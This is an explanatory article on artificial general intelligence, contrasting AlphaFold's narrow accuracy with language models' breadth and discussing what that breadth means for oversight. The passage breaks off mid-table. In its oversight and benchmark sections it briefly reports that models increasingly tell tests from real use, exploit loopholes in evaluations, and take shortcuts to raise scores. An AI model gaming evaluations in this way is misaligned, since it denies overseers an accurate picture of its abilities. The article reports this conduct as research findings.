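# Language models, AlphaFold and general capability: why recent AI systems are seen as steps toward it, and what that means for oversight

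## Narrow systems, general systems and oversight

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems differ in how many kinds of task they can do. A narrow system does only one kind, even if it does that task very well. AlphaFold, from the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, is narrow because it only predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. General capability means competence across many kinds of task, including tasks nobody built the system to do. The usual candidates are large language models, which are neural networks that developers train to predict text and then to follow instructions, reason and use tools.

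Researchers cite both AlphaFold and language models as steps toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most or all cognitive tasks, though they dispute where the threshold lies. Yet both have clear limits. AlphaFold outperforms every scientist at its one task, predicting protein structures, but cannot write a sentence about the result. Language models can write that sentence, translate it and find bugs in software, but Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) observed in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that leading systems early this year still struggled to count the objects in an image.

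AlphaFold and language models support different parts of the argument that AI is moving towards AGI. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, cites AlphaFold, along with chess and Go programs, as proof that machines can exceed the best people at a task. It separately describes a trend away from single-purpose systems and towards flexible ones. Language models are evidence of that flexibility. A forecast of AGI needs both strengths in the same system, and separate evidence for each does not show that they will combine.

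The term "AGI" caught on around the turn of the century among computer scientists who thought their field had narrowed to single tasks such as chess, according to the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* Joanna Bryson, who worked in AI research at the time, remembers the term as a put-down of everyone else's work. She also says some of the "narrow" projects later helped advance the whole field.

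### Breadth, performance, autonomy and learning

Discussions of "general" AI tend to conflate four properties. Breadth is the range of tasks a system can do. Performance is how well it does them, usually compared with people. Autonomy is how much it acts without someone directing it. The fourth property is whether it can learn to do new tasks.

An AI system's generality is not a reliable guide to its autonomy. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) rated several systems on separate scales from 0 to 5. Waymo's self-driving car gets a 4 for autonomy because it handles traffic without human control, though it may ask for help in unusual cases. It gets only a 2 for generality because it can only drive. ChatGPT-3.5, a chatbot from 2022, gets a 3 for generality because it can translate, advise and look things up, but a 2 for autonomy because it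 waits for a user's message and needs someone to check its answers.

People also partly decide how autonomous a system is. In *Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) describe six levels of autonomy, from no AI, through AI as a tool, consultant, collaborator and expert, to AI as a fully autonomous agent. In their account, greater capability "unlocks" the higher levels, but nobody has to use them. A hospital could own a very capable diagnostic system and still set it to give results only when a doctor asks.

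Breadth and the ability to learn are easily confused. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, sort definitions of AGI by whether they require a system to *do* tasks straight away or to be able to *learn* them. A system can be broad merely because its training covered a great deal, and on familiar tasks it will look just like one that learns well. The difference shows only on tasks that the training left out. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* that many current systems learn only during training or "in context", from instructions and examples in the prompt. What a model learns in context does not by itself carry over to the next conversation. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) compares this to amnesia. On its scoring scheme, which covers ten areas of human cognition, GPT-4 scores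 27% and GPT-5 scores 57%.

### The Levels of AGI grid

The best-known attempt to separate breadth from performance is a grid by Morris and colleagues, all then at or associated with Google DeepMind. Its columns are "narrow" (a clearly scoped task or set of tasks) and "general" (a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills), and its rows are levels of performance. The example systems date from 2023, and Morris and colleagues call their placement approximate.

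| Level | Compared with people | Narrow examples | General examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | not applicable | calculator software | people doing piecework through Amazon Mechanical Turk |
| 1: Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa; language models on some tasks, such as short essays | none |
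| 3: Expert | at least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | none |
| 4: Exceptional (at first "Virtuoso") | at least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | none |
| 5: Superhuman | better than everyone | AlphaFold, AlphaZero, Stockfish | none; the name for it would be artificial superintelligence |

Morris and colleagues class AlphaFold as "Superhuman Narrow AI", the top level for narrow systems, and the chatbots of 2023 as "Emerging AGI", the lowest level for general systems that counts as AI. A general system's level depends on the standard it meets on *most* tasks, so it can do much better on a few. They judged the 2023 chatbots Competent at short essays and simple code but only Emerging at mathematics and at getting facts right, and they wanted developers to publish this mix of ratings with each model.

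Level 1 in the table compares a system with unskilled people. From Level 2 on, the comparison is with adults who already have the skill in question, so only programmers count for programming and only fluent readers of English for English. No single person meets the Level 2 standard in most fields at once, so the modest-sounding label "Competent AGI" describes a system with broader abilities than any human. Even an excellent lawyer, for example, is usually worse at chemistry than the median chemist.

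The lack of a task list is harder to repair. Morris and colleagues do not say which tasks make up the general column or what share of them a system must pass, though they guess that the share will be very high but below 100%. Because nobody can list everything a sufficiently general intelligence could do, they propose a "living" test to which examiners keep adding tasks. Examiners can easily show that a system fails such a test by finding something people can typically do that it cannot, but a verdict of "general" is always provisional because they may later find such a failure. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) credits the grid with making breadth an explicit axis but faults it for having no agreed procedure for changing its levels or its choice of tests. As things stand, a company that wanted to move a system up a row would have some room to choose tests that did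 so.

Burnell and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the grid, have since proposed replacing the single level with a profile of ten cognitive faculties, such as perception, memory, reasoning and social cognition. For each faculty, testers would give the system and people the same private tasks and report the percentage of people the system outperforms. The human sample would be a representative group of adults with at least an upper secondary education, whereas the 2023 grid used skilled adults. The new sample sets a much lower bar in any specialist subject, so two statements that an AI "beats half of people" may mean quite different things. The profile keeps a weak faculty visible, where an average would hide it. Burnell and colleagues admit that tests for several faculties, including learning and attention, are largely missing.

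### Generality in degrees

Another objection concerns the columns. A table with a narrow side and a general side invites the question on which side a system falls, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel answer that generality "manifests in degrees rather than as a binary property". Above a null value they set out five gradations:

- G.1, a single speciality: one task, such as one game, with no transfer even to close relatives.
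- G.2, mastery of a task domain: a family of related tasks, such as board games.
- G.3, several domains that call for different abilities, for example language and logic.
- G.4, the majority of human cognitive domains.
- G.5, all of them.

The scale places AlphaGo at G.1, where AlphaFold would presumably also belong, and the Waymo car at G.2. This improves on the two-column grid, which cannot record that a driverless car is broader than a Go program. But the scale is coarse in the range where most of the current argument takes place. ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both score G.3, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet is a later model that could also operate a computer. Telling G.3 from G.4 also still requires counting the domains of human thought, which raises the same problem as the missing task list.

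Goldfeder and colleagues reject human ability as the measure of general intelligence. They argue that people are specialists who cannot see their own blind spots. Magnus Carlsen, the best human chess player, is poor at chess compared with an ordinary computer program, and the tasks that feel basic to us are the ones we evolved to do. They add that, with limited resources, a system that concentrates on a few tasks will beat one that spreads itself over everything. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk have replied that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, and that a brain can in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that no one ever has enough of these.

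Their point about people seems right, but it weakens the grid less than they suppose. Morris and colleagues require competence at most human cognitive tasks, which are a small fraction of all conceivable problems. A proof that no system can excel at everything is little evidence about whether one can excel at those tasks. The trade-off between depth and breadth is the more serious challenge, because it bears directly on whether one system can combine AlphaFold's kind of performance with a language model's range.

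### How researchers measure breadth

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare systems. A harness is the software around a model that feeds it the tasks, stores its notes and carries out its actions. A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so high that researchers can no longer use it to tell them apart.

Burnell and colleagues note that how intelligent a model seems depends on the harness around it, much as a person seems better at arithmetic with a calculator. They still recommend testing the whole system, since that is what people will use, and giving the human participants the same tools. Another approach is to hold the harness constant. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) describes a project that does this, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which runs AI agents through a common harness on nine benchmarks. It also searches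 their logs for the shortcuts that agents often use to raise their scores.

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) examined 60 language model benchmarks for saturation. For each, it compared the gap between the best and fifth-best scores with the expected statistical noise. Nearly half of the benchmarks were saturated by this measure, the older ones more often. Keeping test questions private made little difference, but this evidence is weak because only four of the 60 benchmarks did so. The measure also treats the best score so far as the ceiling, so a benchmark on which the top five models had similar low scores would also count as saturated. "Nearly half" is therefore not the share of benchmarks that AI has solved.

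People who do well on one set of cognitive questions tend to do well on others, so an employer can infer something from a bar exam score about how a person will do work the exam didn't test. Mitchell warns that a machine's score may not support the same inference. A field experiment cited in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) supports her warning. AI improved management consultants' results on some realistic tasks but worsened them on others that looked similar. Researchers call this unevenness "jagged" intelligence. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) attributes it to missing abilities, such as noticing one's own mistakes and recovering from them, and concludes that human intuitions about how an AI's behaviour will carry over from one task to another are badly wrong.

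### The four jobs of oversight

Oversight, by a developer or by outsiders, consists of four jobs: predicting before release what a system will be able to do, testing what it can do, supervising it in use, and correcting it when it goes wrong. All four can be fairly straightforward for a narrow system. People know in advance that a new version of AlphaFold will predict protein structures, though not how accurately. Testers can compare its predictions with structures measured in laboratories. A biologist who uses a prediction can check it the same way, and if the model does badly on some class of proteins, its developer knows what to work on.

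A narrow system can still be dangerous. The Waymo car works in a single domain, but a mistake there can kill someone. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel therefore match the intensity of supervision to a system's autonomy. They propose periodic review for a tightly restricted system and continuous monitoring, with a means of override, for a highly autonomous one. In their account, a system's breadth affects where supervisors should look for problems, because a general system may carry a fault from one sector into another or behave unexpectedly in a use nobody foresaw.

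There are reasons to expect that breadth and speed make AI systems harder to forecast, test, supervise and correct. Nobody can forecast an ability that nobody has thought of. A finite test leaves out most of what users will ask of a broad system, and Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. A supervisor may lack the expertise to judge a general system's work in some fields, or the time to read everything a fast one produces. Correcting one fault may disturb behaviour on other tasks that no one rechecks. Where new models arrive quickly, evidence about the old one may come too late to use, a problem that Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". Other effects may make oversight easier. A language model can answer questions about its work, which AlphaFold cannot, and may help people check the output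 of other systems. A developer who repairs one widely used model also repairs it for all its users at once. The overall effect may well differ among the four jobs, and only evidence from particular cases can settle it.

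## AlphaFold: a narrow system cited as evidence for general AI

AlphaFold predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds up, and its shape largely determines what it does. Biologists can read the sequence quickly, but working out the shape in a laboratory can take months or years. Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021) reported in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* that structures were known for around 100,000 proteins, compared with billions of known sequences.

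The problem AlphaFold addresses is usually called "the protein-folding problem", but Bouatta, Sorger and AlQuraishi (2021), in *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2*, point out that the phrase covers several questions. One is which physical forces turn a loose chain into a folded protein. Another is how proteins fold so quickly. A chain of 100 amino acids would need about 10⁵² years to find the right shape by random search, yet most small proteins fold within seconds. A third, more practical question is what final shape a given sequence produces. AlphaFold answers only this third question. Bouatta and colleagues compare it to a new laboratory technique because it gives the shape without explaining how the chain folds into it.

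### How AlphaFold 2 works

AlphaFold 2, the version that made the system famous, starts from a protein's amino acid sequence. Software searches genetic databases for related proteins in other organisms and lines them up in a table called a "multiple sequence alignment", with one row for each protein and one column for each position in the chain. The table helps predict the protein's shape because when two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a change in one often goes with a change in the other. Positions that vary together across species are therefore probably close in space. The software can also supply the known structures of a few similar proteins.

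The neural network then works with two arrays of numbers. One represents the aligned sequences. The other has an entry for every pair of positions in the protein and comes to represent how the two lie relative to each other. Forty-eight processing blocks, which Jumper and colleagues named Evoformer blocks, update both arrays in turn. Evidence that two positions vary together passes from the sequence array to the pair array, and the pair array influences which positions the network compares in the sequences. The blocks also process positions in threes, because the distances in a real object must be consistent. If A is close to B and B is close to C, then A cannot be far from C.

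A "structure module" turns the result into coordinates. It treats each amino acid as a separate rigid piece, places all the pieces at the same point, and then repeatedly moves and rotates them. It lets the links between neighbours break temporarily so it can adjust one part of the protein without moving the rest. The whole network then runs again on its own output, which Jumper and colleagues call recycling. They traced the intermediate structures over four passes. The network found the right shape for one protein within the first few blocks, but rearranged the pieces of another, from the virus that causes COVID-19, through nearly its full depth.

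AlphaFold 2 also gives each amino acid a confidence score from 0 to 100, the pLDDT (predicted local distance difference test). The score estimates how well the distances around that amino acid will match an experimental structure. Researchers usually take a score above 70 to mean that the protein's backbone is right at that point, and a score above 90 to mean the prediction is very accurate. The score had a correlation of 0.76 with actual accuracy on 10,795 protein chains whose structures laboratories published after the training data ended.

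Jumper and colleagues trained the network on experimental structures from the public Protein Data Bank. They used a trained version to predict about 350,000 more structures, then trained a new network on the high-confidence predictions and the experimental structures together. During training they also hid parts of the alignment and had the network fill them in, much as developers train some language models to fill in missing words.

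### The blind test of 2020

Every two years since 1994, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP) has tested prediction methods on proteins whose structures laboratories have just solved or are about to solve, but have not released. Entrants receive the proteins' sequences and have three weeks to submit predictions. In *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* (2021), Lupas, Pereira and colleagues, who helped to assess the 2020 round (CASP14), describe the design as doubly blind because entrants do not know the answers and assessors do not know whose predictions they are judging.

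Jumper and colleagues report AlphaFold 2's error as a root-mean-square deviation. They lay the predicted backbone over the real one and measure the distance *d* between each of the *N* pairs of matching atoms. The error is then √(Σ*d*²/*N*). The published figures cover only the best-fitting 95% of each protein, which lowers every method's error somewhat. AlphaFold 2's median error across 87 protein domains (parts that fold as a unit) was 0.96 ångströms, where an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre. The next best of the 146 entries had a median error of 2.8 ångströms. A carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide, so AlphaFold 2 was typically off by less than one atom's width and its closest rival by about two atom widths.

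CASP's main measure is the global distance test, which runs from 0 to 100 and is roughly the percentage of a protein's amino acids that a method predicts correctly. Bouatta and colleagues report these scores for the hardest category, proteins with no recognisable relative among the known structures. The best median score was about 40 in 2016. The first AlphaFold reached 58.9 in 2018, and AlphaFold 2 then reached 87. That gain was larger than in any earlier round and would have been hard to predict from the earlier scores.

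AlphaFold 2 did badly on five of the roughly 100 targets. Three were parts of larger assemblies. Laboratories had solved the other two by nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR), which studies proteins in solution, and those reference structures may have been inaccurate. *AlphaFold Models of Small Proteins Rival the Accuracy of Solution NMR Structures* describes three CASP14 targets for which researchers checked AlphaFold 2's prediction and the laboratory's structure against the NMR data. The prediction fitted the data at least as well as the laboratory's structure for two targets, but less well for the third, a protein that moves a great deal.

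AlphaFold 3 followed in 2024 and extended prediction from proteins alone to proteins together with DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs. It relies less on related sequences and generates the positions of atoms by diffusion, which starts from random noise and removes it step by step. Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025), in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, summarise its results on a standard test of predicting where small molecules attach to proteins. AlphaFold 3 placed about 81% of the molecules within 2 ångströms of the right position, compared with 38% for the best earlier program that also had to find the attachment site.

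### A general method and a general system

People usually cite AlphaFold as a step toward general AI because it learned from data and overtook methods that specialists had refined for decades, on a problem scientists had worked on for fifty years. It seems reasonable to expect learning to do the same for other hard problems, but protein structure prediction suited it unusually well. Bouatta and colleagues note that, like the board game Go, structure prediction combines a vast number of possibilities with a clear score and plenty of data. The archive held about 175,000 structures by then, and genetic databases held far more sequences. John Moult, who co-founded CASP, told Randolph, in *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team*, that the company chose a problem on which it could show "in a clean way" whether it had succeeded. Many scientific problems have neither a clear score nor a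 comparable archive. AlphaFold 2's designers also built in a good deal of geometry, including the rule about triangles, so its success is weaker evidence about what a network could learn without their help.

Supporters also point out that AlphaFold and language models share important parts, including attention, a mechanism that lets each element of the input, whether a word or an amino acid, draw information from every other element. The network computes a "query", a "key" and a "value" for each element, and it learns how to do this from data. It compares one element's query with another's key to determine how much of the other's value to pass on. Researchers first developed attention for machine translation, and its success with proteins is good evidence that one family of methods can handle very different material.

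AlphaFold is much weaker evidence for a general system than for a general method. A general method is a way of building and training networks that people can apply to many problems, usually by training a separate network for each. A general system is a single trained network that does many kinds of task. AlphaFold is part of the history of general methods. Google DeepMind has since produced AlphaMissense, which helps judge whether a genetic mutation is harmful, and AlphaGenome, which models how genes behave, as Pushmeet Kohli, its head of science, explained in Deccan Chronicle's *Modern AI Tools Cutting Research Time, Says Google DeepMind Official*. Outside groups have used AlphaFold's design ideas in tools that invent new proteins. Each time, people had to pick the new problem, find suitable data and do more training.

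AlphaFold 2 could do somewhat more than it was trained to do. Its developers trained it to predict the structure of single protein chains, but it could often predict the shape of several identical chains wound around one another, which is still a protein structure problem. AlphaFold therefore supports the argument that learned methods can achieve more than experts expect, but not that a single system will combine what those methods achieve.

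AlphaFold's makers also pursued it as part of a plan to build general AI. "Step one, solve intelligence. Step two, solve everything else," Demis Hassabis says in a 2026 profile in Mint, an Indian newspaper. AlphaFold belongs to step two, but it arrived when step one was far from complete, which suggests that some great scientific problems can be solved without general intelligence. The plan is evidence of the company's motives, and the project surely gave its researchers skills and confidence for later work. Hassabis defines AGI as a system with the full cognitive range of the human brain and now expects it within two to three years. AlphaFold has almost none of that range, so it is little help in judging whether he is right.

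### Physics or patterns?

Another question is how general AlphaFold is within biology. If it learned the physics of molecules, it should handle proteins unlike any that evolution has produced, but if it learned patterns in natural proteins, it might be very accurate on those and unreliable on others.

AlphaFold has a known weakness with proteins that change shape. KaiB, part of the internal clock of some bacteria, switches between two quite different folds, and AlphaFold 2 in its normal form predicts only one of them. Researchers have adapted AlphaFold to find alternative folds, with some success, but *Fold-switching proteins push the boundaries of conformational ensemble prediction* (2026) reports evidence that the successes come from memorised training structures. A related program, trained without the alternative folds, consistently failed to find them. AlphaFold 2's accuracy also drops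 sharply when the database search finds fewer than about 30 related sequences.

Masters and colleagues tested whether AlphaFold 3 and three similar programs had learned the physics of binding. They took an enzyme that binds ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells, and altered the 11 amino acids that hold ATP in place. One version replaced all 11 with glycine, the smallest amino acid, another used a bulky amino acid that should fill the pocket, and a third used replacements with clashing properties. The programs mostly still placed ATP in or near its original position, sometimes with overlapping atoms. The researchers then made the same kinds of change to 285 other protein complexes. AlphaFold 3 kept more than half of the molecules it had originally placed correctly in the same position.

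Some versions of this test are stronger evidence against the programs than others. Masters and colleagues also ran physical simulations of the altered enzyme. ATP stayed bound 61% of the time in the original and 42% of the time in the glycine version, so predicting that it would stay bound in the glycine version was defensible. With the bulky or clashing amino acids, ATP never stayed bound, and the programs were wrong. The input may partly explain these errors. A database search for the altered protein will probably find the same relatives as before, so much of what the network receives has not changed.

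*Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance* (Feldman, Brogi and Skolnick, 2026) went further and tested deliberately disruptive changes to whole proteins. It compared AlphaFold 3's predictions for 200 proteins before and after the changes. For single-chain proteins, the predicted fold on average survived changes to 40% of the amino acids. With 20% changed, the program's overall confidence was still just above the level that researchers usually treat as high. Nobody made the altered proteins in a laboratory, so some may have kept their shape, though it is hard to believe that most did.

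Feldman and colleagues also found that AlphaFold 3's confidence tends to be higher when its training data included a protein of similar shape. When the program produces five candidate structures, the one it ranks highest is the most accurate only about 25% of the time, barely better than picking at random. A wrong pick reduced accuracy by only about 0.01 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, presumably because the candidates were nearly alike, although the worst losses reached 0.17. The confidence score can still help a biologist a lot in deciding which parts of a natural protein's predicted structure to trust, but it is much less useful for judging whether a mutation will severely disrupt the protein.

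Other evidence counts against simple memorisation. In *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes*, Kim, Correy and colleagues (2026) tested AlphaFold 3 on 489 then-unpublished structures of small molecules attached to a coronavirus protein. It placed about 70% of the molecules correctly, against 40% for a conventional program, and did about as well on molecules unlike any in its training data as on more similar ones. However, the protein itself was not new, since public databases already held up to 326 of the team's earlier structures of it. AlphaFold 3 also missed nearly every change in the protein's own shape, predicting none of the 20 cases in which a loop swung open and only 4 of the 19 in which the backbone twisted. Kim and colleagues think such programs learn patterns of interaction and not the deeper physics.

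The best case for something deeper comes from *Neural spectroscopy of AlphaFold2 reveals encoded protein conformational landscapes* (Mehta, 2026). Mehta blurred and weakened the numbers inside AlphaFold 2 and observed how its predictions broke down. For ubiquitin, a small and very stable protein, the predicted contacts broke in the order that decades of laboratory experiments had established. Random changes of the same size produced only meaningless structures. So the network seems to hold some information about which parts of a protein are most stable, although nobody trained it to provide that. The same method did not reveal the second fold of the protein KaiB. The paper is a preprint by one independent researcher and covers three proteins, so the work needs repeating on many more.

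The evidence suggests that AlphaFold has learned regularities that hold across natural proteins, including many it never saw, but that often fail when someone changes a protein in ways evolution would not. Even within its one task, then, AlphaFold has limits that the CASP scores did not show.

### The end of the AlphaFold team

On 19 June 2026 John Jumper, who had led the AlphaFold team and shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Hassabis, announced that he was leaving for Anthropic, a rival AI company (Constantin, 2026, *Nobel laureate John Jumper is leaving Google DeepMind for Anthropic*). He had already left protein research. He spent his final period at Google working on AI coding tools, according to Mint's *Google DeepMind loses Nobel laureate John Jumper to Anthropic*.

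A few weeks later the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had dissolved the dedicated AlphaFold team. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind dismantles its AlphaFold team as key authors leave for Anthropic*, most of the original authors had moved to other projects, including work on Google's Gemini language model, and nearly a quarter of the full-time staff among them had left the company. The company told Randolph that many of the moves were more than a year old. AlphaFold's public database and prediction server remain available.

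The break-up of the AlphaFold team does not by itself show that general systems have beaten narrow ones, though Kohli's comments give that reading some support. He told the Financial Times that the company had spent nine years on "grand challenges", each with a concrete goal, and that "the strategy has evolved". It now also builds Gemini-based systems to assist scientists and eventually to automate parts of their work. But some of the AlphaFold researchers went to specialised projects in enzyme design, genomics and nuclear fusion, and Moult found the break-up unsurprising because the team had done what it set out to do.

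### Why AlphaFold was easy to check

AlphaFold 2 produces one kind of output, so scientists could agree on how to score it before they saw any results. CASP kept the answers secret, so DeepMind could not fit its system to them. When laboratories check a prediction today, the confidence score helps them decide where to look first. Scientists can do all of this without understanding what happens inside the network. Proposals to build more tools like AlphaFold instead of general systems are appealing partly because such tools are easy to check.

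The uses of AlphaFold's predictions are much harder to establish. Kohli says more than three million researchers have used the system, and Randolph mentions work toward a malaria vaccine and hardier crops. CASP tested whether AlphaFold 2 could predict the shapes of particular proteins, but not whether it could guide the design of new ones. Some design tools now rely on it for that, repeatedly changing a protein's sequence and using AlphaFold's output to decide what to change next. Feldman and colleagues warn that if the predicted shape barely responds to these changes, the output provides little useful guidance. They suggest this may be one reason some designs with high-confidence predictions fail in the laboratory.

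Laboratory testing is an adequate safeguard against most such failures, since a protein that does not fold wastes little more than time and money. A design that works raises different questions, such as whether a drug is safe or who should be allowed to make the protein. An accurate structure does not settle these questions, so the people who supervise drug trials or crop releases have to decide them case by case.

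## Language models: many skills from one training method

AlphaFold learned from molecules and is useful only for molecules. A language model learns about many subjects, even though its first training task looks just as narrow. The model reads a stretch of text and predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. People write about almost everything, so a model that predicts every kind of text well has to pick up a good deal about the subjects too.

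### What text prediction rewards

The model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. The training program then checks which token really came next and charges a penalty, the negative natural logarithm of that token's probability. If the model gave the right token a probability of 0.9, the penalty is 0.11. If it gave it only 0.1, the penalty is 2.3. Over a text of *N* tokens, the average penalty is

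*L* = −(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*(token | all earlier tokens)

An algorithm then slightly changes the model's parameters, the billions of adjustable numbers inside it, to lower *L*. It repeats this over trillions of tokens.

Predicting the next word takes different knowledge in different texts. Grammar helps after "The dogs in the yard", where "are" is more likely than "is". Geography helps after "Lima is the capital of", and arithmetic helps after "347 + 285 =". A model could memorise sums, but there are 810,000 ordered pairs of three-digit numbers, and most rarely appear in text. A rule for addition takes far less space than a list of sums and also works for pairs missing from the text. Training can therefore favour the rule, even though nobody set out to teach arithmetic.

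Learning to predict text can give a model many skills, but it doesn't guarantee any particular one. Training rewards whatever lowers the prediction error, including shortcuts. Arithmetic makes up so little of the world's text that a model can predict well overall and still add badly. Training also doesn't reward truth as such, so where writers usually repeat a popular misconception, the model does best by predicting it. Average error falls fairly steadily as developers enlarge their models, but individual skills may not improve as smoothly.

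Researchers often restate the error as "perplexity", which is *e* raised to the power *L*. A perplexity of 8 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. According to the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI #197*, OpenAI published the perplexity of its models over time in late 2026 and proposed it as a measure of progress.

### Instructions, rewards and tools

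A model trained only to predict text makes a poor assistant. It may answer a question with more questions, because lists of questions are common online. Developers therefore train it further on instructions paired with good responses. *On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) points out that the makers of early instruction-trained models such as T0 and FLAN-T5 trained them on many tasks, worded in varied ways, so that they would also cope with new ones. Developers usually then have people compare pairs of responses. A second network learns to predict these people's preferences, and the developers adjust the language model to produce responses that this network rates highly.

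In reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, the model writes many attempts at, say, a maths problem, including the working. A program checks each final answer, and training makes the model more likely to produce the kind of working that led to right answers. Developers do the same with computer code, which they can run against tests. Researchers call models trained this way "reasoning models". This training can take a model beyond imitation because nobody has to supply the working, but it needs a reliable check. A program can mark a sum much more easily than a short story, which is probably one reason models have improved faster at some things than at others.

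Tools further extend what a model can do. The model writes a request, such as a search query or a short program, in an agreed format. The harness carries out the request and adds the result to the text the model reads next. A model that multiplies unreliably can then use a calculator.

Current language models have many skills partly because their training text is varied and partly because developers deliberately train them on many kinds of task. Outsiders can find it hard to tell which of the two produced a given skill. This matters for forecasting, because a skill that developers trained for is much less surprising than one that nobody intended.

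### Learning from the prompt

Models can also pick up a task from the prompt. Take this one:

```
4 → 9
7 → 15
10 → 21
6 →
```

The prompt does not state the rule. The first line alone would fit "add 5", but the second rules that out, and all three fit "double it and add 1". A model that continues with 13 has found the rule from three examples, without any change to its parameters. The examples affect the prediction only because they are part of the text the model is continuing. This is called in-context learning. Number puzzles are common in training text, though, so the model may just have recognised a familiar kind. Researchers call a prompt with no examples "zero-shot" and one with several "few-shot".

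*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown et al., 2020) made in-context learning famous. It introduced GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion parameters. The researchers gave GPT-3 instructions and typically 10 to 100 examples in the prompt, with no further training. On TriviaQA, a set of general knowledge questions, it scored 64% with no examples and 71% with several. The higher score beat earlier systems that had been trained for the test and, like GPT-3, could not look anything up. GPT-3 got every two-digit addition right, about 80% of three-digit additions and less than 10% of five-digit ones. It did no better than chance at judging whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences.

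Brown and colleagues also searched the training text for 2,000 of the three-digit addition problems and found only 17, so GPT-3 had not simply memorised the answers. It had learned something about addition that worked for short numbers but failed for longer ones. A person who knew the rule would find longer sums tedious but no harder in principle.

### "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence"

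The boldest early claim about this breadth came in March 2023 in *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, by Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft Research, who had used an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4 before its release. Because they did not know what was in its training data, they mostly avoided standard benchmarks and made up tasks that seemed unlikely to be there. They asked for a rhyming proof that there are infinitely many primes, and for a stable way to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail. They had it draw a unicorn by writing code in a language meant for technical diagrams. Then they deleted the horn from the code and asked the model to put it back, which it did in roughly the right place. It also did about as well as human users of a programming site on problems the site published after the model's training data ended.

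"Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence" concluded that one could reasonably view GPT-4 as an early and incomplete form of AGI. The paper also described the model's failures. For example, when asked for 7 × 4 + 8 × 8, GPT-4 answered 88 instead of 92, though it did much better on such sums when told to write out the steps.

Critics objected that test material might have been in the training data. OpenAI had not disclosed the data, so outsiders could not check. The engineer Horace He reported that the released GPT-4 solved ten out of ten easy problems from before 2021 on Codeforces, a programming competition site, and none of ten recent ones. His test was small, but the gap is hard to explain if GPT-4 could solve problems at that level without having seen them. The objection is weaker for the missing horn, since a memorised unicorn would not have indicated where to repair a damaged one.

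Another weakness of *Sparks* was its reliance on hand-picked examples, which showed that the model could do something once but not how often it failed. Bubeck and colleagues admitted that their approach was informal. Outside researchers couldn't repeat the work because OpenAI changed the model before release, partly to make it safer. *Sparks* was therefore decent evidence that the model had a broad range of skills, but poor evidence that it was reliable.

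Public models have since gone far beyond it. According to Mowshowitz's *AI #195*, by November 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had recently released Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Neon. Later that month, *AI #196* reported that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, and that Anthropic had then used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. The proof is in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. This is a commentator's summary rather than a mathematician's verdict, but it suggests how far the discussion has moved from sums like 7 × 4 + 8 × 8.

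### One ability or several?

This breadth could come from one underlying ability that helps with everything, or from many separate skills that training happens to improve together. Psychologists have debated the same question about people since 1904, when Charles Spearman proposed that a single "general intelligence", or *g*, explains why people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Researchers now analyze AI models' test scores in the same way.

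Suppose they give many models four tests, in law, history, maths and coding, and work out how strongly each pair of tests correlates. A correlation of 1 means that two tests separate the models in exactly the same way, and 0 means that the scores have no linear relation. Here are two invented cases:

| | Law with history | Maths with coding | Every other pair | Largest component | Second component |
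|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case A | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 85% | 5% |
| Case B | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 55% | 35% |

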